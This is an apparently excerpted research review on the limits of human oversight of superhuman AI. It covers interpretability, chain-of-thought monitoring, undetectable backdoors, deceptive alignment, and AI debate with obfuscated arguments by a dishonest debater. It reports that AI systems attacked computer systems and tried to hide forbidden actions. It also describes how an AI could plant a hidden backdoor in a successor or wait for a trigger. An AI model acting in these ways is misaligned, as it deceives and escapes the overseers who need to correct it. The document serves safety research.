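These cases show that an AI can find something that people could not, and that people can still learn from it. But mathematics is a favourable place to look for such cases, because mathematicians only accept a result if it comes with a proof or an example they can check, and a proof is already a series of small steps. An AI might also guess correctly at theorems it cannot prove, as Ramanujan seemed to, but those guesses would not appear on any list of AI's mathematical achievements.

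### Accurate predictions without reasons

A network can make predictions without giving reasons for them. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a network trained at Google on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not known that such photographs reveal a patient's sex.

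Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a neural network to find differences between men's and women's eyes. For some years, networks' ability to tell the two apart had looked like a good example of an ability with nothing for people to learn. The researchers trained their own network and used tools that highlight the parts of an image that influence its answer. They identified 14 possible differences this way, and five remained after tests on two new sets of photographs. On average, for instance, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches.

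They taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's. After the training, they did significantly better. So people could learn at least part of what the network used, but without the network they wouldn't have known where to look. Five average differences are unlikely to account for 97% accuracy, so the rest of Google's result remains unexplained.

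The remainder could consist of many small clues. Suppose men's and women's eyes differ in 700 independent ways, each by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Given one man's eye and one woman's, someone using only one of these differences would pick the man's about 53% of the time, while a program combining all 700 would be right about 97% of the time. People could easily understand each clue and test it against past photographs, so they could check the argument for the program's prediction. But nobody could learn to tell the eyes apart at a glance this way, and there might be no shorter explanation.

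If people accepted only weather forecasts whose reasons they could follow, they might give up some accuracy. A conventional forecast comes from equations that describe how air moves and exchanges heat, so an expert can trace it back to known physics. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, learned from about 40 years of weather records without those equations. Lam and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning skillful global medium-range weather forecasting* that GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy.

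The weather has causes that people understand, but they don't have an account of how GraphCast gets from today's weather to next week's. A judge who accepted only forecasts backed by the conventional calculation would usually get a less accurate forecast, which is a small-scale version of the loss Shlegeris predicted. People still use forecasts like GraphCast's, which they trust because of their track record.

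### Inside language models

Shlegeris's reason for doubt applies best to language models, because they learn from human writing. For years, researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hoped to explain such models completely. They wanted to break a network into parts people could understand and show how those parts together produce its behaviour.

Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind switched from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's team now focuses on work that could help with safety within 18 months.

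This is only weak evidence that no complete explanation exists. Lindsey also says the team is needed for more urgent work, because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. A team in that position might postpone the search for a complete explanation even if it expected to find one eventually.

Work on partial explanations is going better. Anthropic has had some success translating a model's internal activity into text. It uses such tools to monitor models in production but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. One method, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. (Its only connection to the Jacobian conjecture is that both use the same kind of derivative.) Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report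 early results from a version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

The success of these tools is evidence that language models use many human concepts. But a tool that describes a model's activity in words may miss a concept that people have no word for, or replace it with the nearest familiar one. Schut and colleagues similarly complain that most research in the field tries to fit everything a machine knows into what people already know.

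Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Until recently, researchers could learn a lot about a model's reasoning by reading this text. But models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a chain of thought.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Later training can give models more control over what they write in their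 chain of thought. Wang and colleagues accept that neither measure is a perfect guide to how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve.

The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between predicting text and unwritten reasoning. This complicates Shlegeris's reason for doubt. Training on human writing may give a model human concepts, but the model has to put less of its reasoning into words as it gets better at predicting that writing.

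People may still be able to understand reasoning that a model doesn't write out. A person who adds two numbers in their head follows steps that anyone could check on paper, and a model may do silently what an older model would have written out. But researchers can no longer confirm this by reading the chain of thought, so they have to rely more on tools for inspecting the network, and these tools are still unreliable.

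### Is there no structure, or has nobody found it?

None of these cases shows that a superhuman ability has no structure people could follow. In several of them, people found nothing until they knew where to look. Researchers had no idea how to recognise a patient's sex from an eye until they studied a network that could do it. Nobody understood the Riemann proof as of early December 2026, but it had been public for only two weeks, which is too short a time to conclude much.

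Failure to find an explanation for a superhuman ability is stronger evidence that none exists if many people have looked hard for a long time. It still isn't proof, because proof would require ruling out explanations nobody has thought of. The claim that some abilities have no structure people can follow is therefore much harder to prove than the claim that people just haven't found the structure yet.

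But the successes also don't show that all superhuman abilities have a structure people can follow. Researchers chose the chess concepts because another network could learn them, and mathematicians chose results they could check. The five differences between men's and women's eyes explain only part of the network's accuracy. The evidence better supports Shlegeris's weaker claim, that AI uses concepts people can't understand quickly, than his stronger one, that people could never understand some of them.

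Oversight can run into trouble even if a network has a structure that people could follow. Shlegeris pointed out that people might understand the structure if someone explained it, while developers have no way to train a model to find that explanation. Developers deciding this month whether to release a model would then be no better off than if the structure did not exist.

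## What do the examples from cryptography show?

Cryptographers look for problems that nobody can solve in a realistic time but whose answers are easy to check. Many of these problems are simple enough to explain to a schoolchild, unlike the unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's network. They show that overseers can fully understand a question and still be unable to answer it.

### Easy to multiply, hard to undo

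Multiplying 53 by 61 takes a few seconds on paper and gives 3,233. Someone given only 3,233 could find the two primes by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but would not succeed until the sixteenth prime, 53. Cryptographers call a function *one-way* if a computer can calculate it quickly but no efficient algorithm can reverse it except in a tiny fraction of cases. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate.

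RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number (2,048 digits in binary) that RSA Laboratories made by multiplying two secret primes and published as a challenge. RSA encryption relies on numbers of this kind. The smaller prime could be as large as 10³⁰⁸, so a billion computers each trying a billion numbers a second could take more than 10²⁸² years to find it. Faster methods exist, but no published one is feasible on ordinary computers.

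Even so, anyone with a computer can quickly prove that such a number is not prime. Dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2³²³² by 3,233 leaves 1,581, so 3,233 must have smaller factors, though the test doesn't find them. The computer finds the remainder by repeated squaring, in 11 steps for 3,233 and about 2,000 for RSA-2048.

### A debate about RSA-2048

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a hypothetical debate between two AIs over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest AI runs a test like the one above and finds that the number is not prime. It then argues that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable.

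The dishonest AI picks a number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest AI knows that at least one of these is false, because its own proof is sound. But the dishonest AI has chosen X so that, as far as either of them can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. For 3,233 and X = 50, the second claim is false, because both primes are above 50. For RSA-2048, the honest AI could work out which claim to attack only if it could factor the number. If it could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller prime, about 1,024 correct choices would be enough to identify the prime.

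So the honest AI has to guess. The dishonest AI then splits the disputed claim again, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check, such as whether one particular number divides RSA-2048. It almost certainly doesn't, so the dishonest AI is right about the only claim the judge checks.

The dishonest AI can also make the same objection to the honest proof, claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere without being able to say where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who can't locate the supposed flaw, and every step the judge checks is correct. The theorem that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE doesn't help, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number.

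Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest AI could explain that finding a mistake in its proof would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, but failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. Judges could learn to recognise arguments like the dishonest one, and the rules could ban them.

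The doubly-efficient protocol from 2023 would also block the dishonest argument, because it requires the proposer to write out every step, and nobody could write out a search through 10³⁰⁸ numbers. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 only as a simple illustration of obfuscated arguments, and worry more about examples from physics that are harder to recognise.

### Is there any input that makes a system misbehave?

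Overseers want to know whether an AI would do something terrible in a situation they have not tested. In 2021, Shlegeris used RSA-2048 to illustrate why amplified overseers might be unable to answer that question.

Suppose a program deletes every file it can reach if someone gives it a prime factor of RSA-2048, and otherwise behaves well. Testers could try inputs for the rest of their lives without seeing this happen. If someone later published the factors, anyone could trigger the deletion.

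A programmer who read this program would notice the condition at once, without having to find the factors. If overseers can't read the system, as with most of a neural network, they have to search for bad inputs instead, and a system that reads 1,000 binary digits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Finding one bad input would show that they exist, but a proof that there are none might be far too long to write down.

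Factoring is easier in this respect, because anyone who knew the two primes could use them to prove that RSA-2048 has a factor in one range and none in another.

Mainly for emphasis, Shlegeris classed such questions as a practical difficulty, along with quality control on human feedback. He thought existing proposals might fall short of the unaligned benchmark even if overseers never faced an infeasible search, and that arguments about such searches distracted people from this possibility.

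Rohin Shah would have counted these examples as a limit on the theory. Another reader agreed, arguing that they restrict what a proposal could achieve however well people carried it out. This classification seems more natural, since no improvement in engineering would let anyone try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs one by one.

However, an unaligned AI could not complete the search either, so the example does not show that such an AI would be better at useful work. Its developers don't have to answer the question, but anyone who wants to guarantee good behaviour on every input does.

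### Hidden backdoors and scrambled programs

Some systems are hard to inspect because someone designed them to be. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret trigger. For example, a bank might pay an outside company to train a model that decides who gets a loan. The model does well in tests, but the company secretly sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits on the form.

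*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any model such that nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. It also proves that for some simple networks, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to its weights and training data. This second result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

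The networks in the full-access result have a single hidden layer. Slides from an MIT course describe a later construction that works for deeper networks, but it still needs a random first layer that compresses the input.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, replied by asking for less. Overseers may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise a trigger when it arrives. The paper studies this as a game:

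1. The attacker chooses a clean function that answers "yes" or "no".
2. The game picks one input at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the clean function on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, and has to say which.

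A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn functions of that type. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. If d is a billion and the functions differ on one input in a trillion, then d × ε is 0.001, and the defender's chance of losing is at most a fixed multiple of 0.001.

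The defender wins by training several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers. Most samples will contain no input where the backdoor changes the answer, so the new models will behave much like the clean original. If most of their answers to the current input differ from the suspect model's, the defender treats that input as a trigger.

With realistic computing power, this method still works for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. It does not work for programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program with a technique called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. Suppose two programs of the same length add up the numbers from 1 to n, one with a loop and the other with a formula. After scrambling, both still give the right answers, but no efficient algorithm can determine which one used the loop.

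Christiano and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions and efficient scrambling methods exist, an attacker can use scrambling to hide a change to a single answer of a program. A defender who has the whole program and the input that triggers the change still does hardly better than guessing.

### Finding, checking and knowing that there is something to find

These examples fail in different ways:

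| What overseers need | Can they find it? | Can they check it once they have it? | Do they know it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factors of RSA-2048 | No published feasible method | Yes, by multiplying | Yes |
| An input that makes an unreadable system misbehave | Perhaps not | Yes, if the harm is obvious | No |
| The trigger for a planted backdoor | Not without the key | Yes, if they can see that the output is wrong | No |
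| Whether a given input triggers a scrambled program | They already have the input | No | No |

Scrambled programs pose the most serious problem for oversight, because debate and similar schemes depend on people being able to check an answer once someone points it out. But the theorem concerns a single "yes" or "no" that the defender has no other way to judge. If a trigger made a model write malicious code, a reviewer might recognise the danger without knowing about the trigger.

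Given unlimited time, people could factor RSA-2048 by long division, so a claim that they could check an AI's work "in principle" means little without an estimate of how long that would take.

With unlimited time, people could also run a scrambled program on every possible input, but they could not always tell whether someone had planted a backdoor in a model. In the construction from the MIT slides, backdoored models are statistically almost identical to honest ones, so even a test with unlimited time would do little better than chance. Honest models have the same kind of weakness, but nobody has a key that makes it easy to exploit.

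### Do trained models resemble these cases?

Cryptographers design their problems to be hard, whereas developers train a model to do well at its tasks. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled programs in the proof. It is much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still can't understand most of what happens inside one.

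ARC studies backdoors because of *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. The "trigger" would be any sign that training is over. The comparison is imperfect because the trigger in the game is random, while a deceptive AI would decide when to act by reasoning about its situation. Training new models as a defence might also fail, since they could become deceptive in the same way as the first.

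*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason for optimism about rules that a model learns from examples. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels on some of the examples. If those labels teach the model to recognise triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and get a detector. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

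Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

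After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models recognised new triggers under the easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85–93%. Under the hard rule, both did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

The defender in this experiment started with labelled examples of triggers, which could be the hardest thing to get in practice. Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or connect the model to an outside program. The last exception matters for AI agents that can run code, because they could use existing cryptography without learning it during training.

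Unlike the defender in the 2024 game, developers also have the training data and can record the whole training process. ARC points out that its scrambled program would be easy to expose if the defender had the attacker's secret key, and hopes that training records could similarly help expose deceptive AI.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a comparable precaution for the bank. The trainer plants their full-access backdoors by tampering only with random numbers, so the bank could supply those numbers itself and demand proof that the trainer used them. This works if the bank is paying only for computing power, but it is much harder if the bank also relies on the trainer's expertise.

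### Could the AI know the answer?

In the RSA-2048 debate, neither AI knows the factors, so the overseers are not missing anything the AIs know. The example is still a problem for debate, because a dishonest AI can exploit its opponent's ignorance of the factors.

Someone who creates a problem of this kind, however, can start from the answer. RSA Laboratories chose two primes and multiplied them, and a trainer who plants a backdoor has the key from the beginning. If a company lets an AI train its own successors, as some plans for automating alignment research would, the AI could be in the trainer's position and the company in the bank's. The AI could reveal the key to prove that it had planted a backdoor, but unless it did, the company might have no efficient way to find out.

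An AI might also know its plan without knowing what input would trigger the plan. It could decide to behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, assuming that anyone who had them probably lived in a later, more advanced world. No feasible test would trigger the plan, but overseers might discover it if they could read the AI's reasoning.

### Assumptions that nobody has proved

These results all depend on some problems being hard, and nobody has proved that they are. A proof that any one-way function exists would prove that P and NP differ. If P equals NP, there are polynomial-time algorithms for factoring numbers and for finding inputs that make a system visibly misbehave, although they might still be too slow to use. With a practical factoring algorithm, the honest AI in the RSA-2048 debate could find the factors and use them to attack the false claim.

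AI has already overturned one important assumption about hardness. The exponential time hypothesis concerns logical expressions whose variables can each be true or false. Trying every combination to see whether one makes the expression true can take 2ⁿ attempts for n variables, and the hypothesis was that the time any method needs in the worst case also grows exponentially. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

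The refutation has no immediate practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm still tries every combination when the expression has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an expression that large. The result does not settle whether P equals NP.

The full-access backdoor theorem relies on lattices, and on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices that AI had found. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) distinguishes structured lattices, which have algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient, from generic lattices, which lack these patterns. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. Its running time grows roughly like n^(log n), far more slowly than exponentially. For n = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms,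 n^(log n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The backdoor theorem assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard, so this algorithm does not undermine it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on the main encryption systems built on unstructured lattices, using either ordinary or quantum computers. Some of the other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. If anything, the November results slightly support the theorem's assumption. Even against structured lattices, the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest standard keys.

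RSA-2048 is less secure than this in one respect, because a large enough quantum computer could factor it. It may also face a newer threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed a valid new discovery the next day but would not name the algorithms. The public therefore doesn't know whether RSA is affected. If it is, researchers could replace RSA-2048 in their examples with another problem that still appears to be one-way.

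## What if a checkable argument exists but is too long to search?

Doubly-efficient debate needs very little human time, but the proposer still has to write out every step, and some arguments are too long for that. An AI might reach an answer in a million steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people could follow would take a trillion. The task is still within the in-principle limit, because a person could judge any of those trillion steps. Researchers hoped that debate could test such an argument without anyone writing it all out.

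### One path through an enormous argument

Such an argument is shaped like a tree. The main claim rests on a few smaller claims, which rest on still smaller ones, down to claims that a person can judge. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes explained that both debaters have the tree in mind but the judge sees only one path down it. The challenger steers towards a claim it thinks is false. If the claim at the bottom turns out to be true, the judge has evidence that the whole tree is sound, because a capable challenger would have steered towards a false claim if there were one.

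*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a formal version with two oracles. The human oracle answers questions that a person can judge. The AI oracle answers all of those and some that no person can judge, and either oracle may reply "I don't know". The post assumes that people could follow a longer series of steps in place of any single answer from the AI oracle. Suppose the AI's solution takes a million steps, and justifying each one to a person takes another million. The debate then runs as follows:

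1. The proposer writes out its million steps.
2. The challenger disputes one of them.
3. The proposer writes out the million human-checkable steps behind the disputed one.
4. The challenger disputes one of those.
5. A person judges that step, which decides the debate.

The proposer writes two million steps instead of 10¹². The difference grows with each extra level. With three, an AI writing a million steps per second would need three seconds for the debate and more than 30,000 years for the full argument.

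This depends on the challenger disputing the right step. Under the rules Barnes and Christiano tested, the debaters chose where the debate went next, because a judge who didn't understand the subject could only guess. Each choice lowered the debater's score slightly. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was would regain the lost points on reaching it, while a dishonest one would keep losing points without finding a mistake.

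But the honest challenger may not know where the mistake is. With two oracles, a dishonest proposer can give confident answers to questions on which the AI oracle would say "I don't know". In the worst case, the proposer does this at all million steps and gets exactly one wrong. The challenger may be certain that the conclusion is false and still have to check every step to show why, which again takes 10¹² steps.

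### What happened when people tried it

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people. The debaters understood physics well and stood in for AIs that know more than their overseers. The judges were online workers, and many of the early ones paid little attention. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful judges who would still find the debate questions hard.

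The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that test understanding more than calculation. Besides the problem about the iceberg with an air bubble, the researchers studied one about a train on a circular track and one about a ball on a string.

Barnes and colleagues describe an early debate from 2019, in which Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that one pipe squirts further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

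By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could make an argument like this, which they call an *obfuscated argument*, for every physics question they were studying. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, and a few bad steps among many are enough to make it false. Neither knows which steps are bad, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

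Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and exactly one is flawed. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 5,000 for an even chance. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were flawed, the same 100 checks would find a flaw in an argument with 100 flawed steps about 63% of the time. Length therefore becomes a problem when a single flawed step is enough to make the conclusion false.

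If judges rejected every long argument in which one mistake would be fatal, they would often reject honest arguments too. Barnes and Christiano drew out honest arguments for some of their questions, and two of these had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. For the claims at the bottom, the widest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was too much to ask. Such small differences add up. If 30 claims each had an independent 4% chance of being false, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%.

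The two kinds of argument compare as follows:

| | Honest long argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | True | False |
| Flawed steps | None | One or a few |
| The opponent's objection | There is a flaw somewhere | There is a flaw somewhere |
| A step checked at random | Correct | Almost always correct |

A mismatch between an argument and how the debater actually reached the conclusion doesn't show that the argument is obfuscated, because an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge. Another suggestion was to hold a second debate about whether the argument is suspicious, but an expert's suspicion may rest on experience the judge lacks. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy, but that feeling is hard to justify to someone who hasn't.

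The evidence that this happens often is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised debater could produce them, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. RSA-2048 shows that such arguments are possible, but not how common they would be in debates about engineering or medicine.

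### What bounded debaters can establish

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

The letters stand for Merlin, a powerful wizard whom nobody can trust, and Arthur, a king with limited time. Merlin writes a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may make random choices, such as which parts to examine. If the claim is true, some proof must convince Arthur at least two-thirds of the time. If it is false, no proof may convince him more than one-third of the time. Arthur can repeat the check to make mistakes rarer.

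MA is NP with a checker that can use randomness and may err with small probability. Most complexity theorists suspect the two classes are equal. Debate was supposed to go far beyond NP, which corresponds to the answers people can already judge.

In practice, this means the AIs must be able to write out the whole argument. Developers could then train a model to imitate a human judge and have it check every step, which would leave little need for a clever debate. People would still gain a lot, because the argument could be far longer than anyone could read, though it would have to be short compared with the computation used in training.

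Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no argument that short. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in a claim even when they could not bring a layperson to that confidence step by step in a reasonable time. Without the experts' concepts, the reasoning can become very long. The difficulty would be greater for an AI with better concepts than any expert.

### Setting the proposer a similar problem

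*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a way to expose a proposer that only pretends to know the answers. The challenger constructs a question that resembles the disputed ones but whose answer it already knows. It then asks a fresh copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate. If the copy fails, the challenger can continue the debate on that question and prove its answer. If the copy succeeds, the challenger has to dispute one of the original steps.

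This works well for factoring. Suppose a proposer has divided the numbers below RSA-2048 into intervals and claims to know that none contains a factor. The challenger picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks the fresh copy which intervals contain the factors of the result. The copy can't identify them, so the proposer probably had no basis for its claims about RSA-2048 either.

The method requires that the challenger can make up questions with known answers and that the copy can't tell them from the real ones. The post gives a counterexample to the first requirement using a cryptographic hash function, which researchers believe to be one-way and whose outputs look random. If the challenger can choose the output, it can pick an input, compute the output, and then ask for an input that produces it. But if every question of that type requires the same fixed output, the challenger can't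 make up a solved example, because finding even one input that produces that output is too hard.

A possible repair is to require that each type of question come up together with its opposite, which would make solved examples easy to produce. But the opposite of an easy question can be very hard, so this would require AIs to solve problems that are probably out of their reach. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route between two points that is *shorter* than a given length, but no efficient method is known for deciding whether it has one that is *longer* and never visits the same point twice.

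The second requirement also has a problem. A reader pointed out that the fresh copy could answer "I don't know" to the made-up question while the original proposer kept claiming to know the answers to the real ones. That would count against the proposer only if the questions were equally hard, and the researchers did not know how to define equal difficulty in a useful way.

### Making the proposer find the error

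In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits up the claim, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works roughly like this:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
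3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains points if these imply a change in the direction it predicted, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the main claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and both AIs know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%. The prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 points if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" would do no better. In ordinary recursive debate the challenger loses if nobody can find the flaw, but here the prover loses.

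An honest prover faces the opposite danger, that the estimator will shift many probabilities slightly and so cast doubt on a true claim. The protocol protects the prover only if its argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of having a different answer from the correct one. The argument is ρ-stable if the following always holds, however the errors are connected:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

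Suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. To overturn it, 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000. Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to fail, because the errors could be correlated so that exactly one step is always wrong.

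If an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, the theorem guarantees the prover an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. Each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so catching the estimator in one inconsistency makes up for all earlier losses. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can always limit the average score to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover gets right, even if the prover uses unstable or obfuscated arguments.

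The estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each claim has few subclaims. But the bound on its computation grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by more than a billion. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. The theorem guarantees a good estimator for each fixed prover, but not a single estimator that beats every prover. The paper's original 2025 version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

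*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol on an online forum, where Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was doing this without rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

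The objection seems right about the examples, because the protocol does reject true claims that have only unstable arguments. How much this matters depends on how often an honest debater could find a stable argument instead. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that people should distrust an unstable argument anyway if it rests on many uncertain human judgements. If each judgement has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a chain of 1,000 is entirely right only 37% of the time. Mathematical proofs are an exception because their steps can be much more certain. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

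### Penalising fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The challenger does not have to estimate any probabilities:

1. The proposer splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Under an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, these answers must lead to the proposer's conclusion.
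2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the claim that remains. The proposer loses if its answer was wrong.

The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*. To calculate it, the challenger gives each subclaim a weight and solves this problem:

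minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q such that the weights in every set B add up to at least 1

- q is the number of subclaims.
- tᵢ is the weight of subclaim i, which cannot be negative.
- B is any set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all wrong.

The smallest possible total is the sensitivity, ρ, which is also the smallest value for which the argument is ρ-stable. The challenger picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If the proposer's conclusion is wrong, the proposer's wrong answers must form one of the sets B, so their weights add up to at least 1. The challenger therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, without knowing which answers are wrong.

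Suppose the proposer says that six out of nine studies support a claim, and the rule is a majority vote. Any two errors among the six would overturn the result, so each of the six gets a weight of ½. The total weight, ρ, is 3, and the challenger has at least a one-in-three chance of picking a wrong answer if the conclusion is false. Li and colleagues contrast this with a claim that 50 out of 99 papers are in favour. One error would overturn that result, so ρ is 50 and the challenger might have to check all 50 papers.

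If the argument about nine studies continues for five rounds with the same proportions, a single debate has at least a 1 in 3⁵, or 1 in 243, chance of exposing a false claim. About 1,120 debates are enough for a 99% chance of exposing it. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take 9⁵, or 59,049, human judgements.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate with a guarantee that applies to every individual question, provided the debate runs enough times. In their version, each side also does best by being honest whatever the other side does, which should make training easier and more stable than if one side's best strategy depended on the other's.

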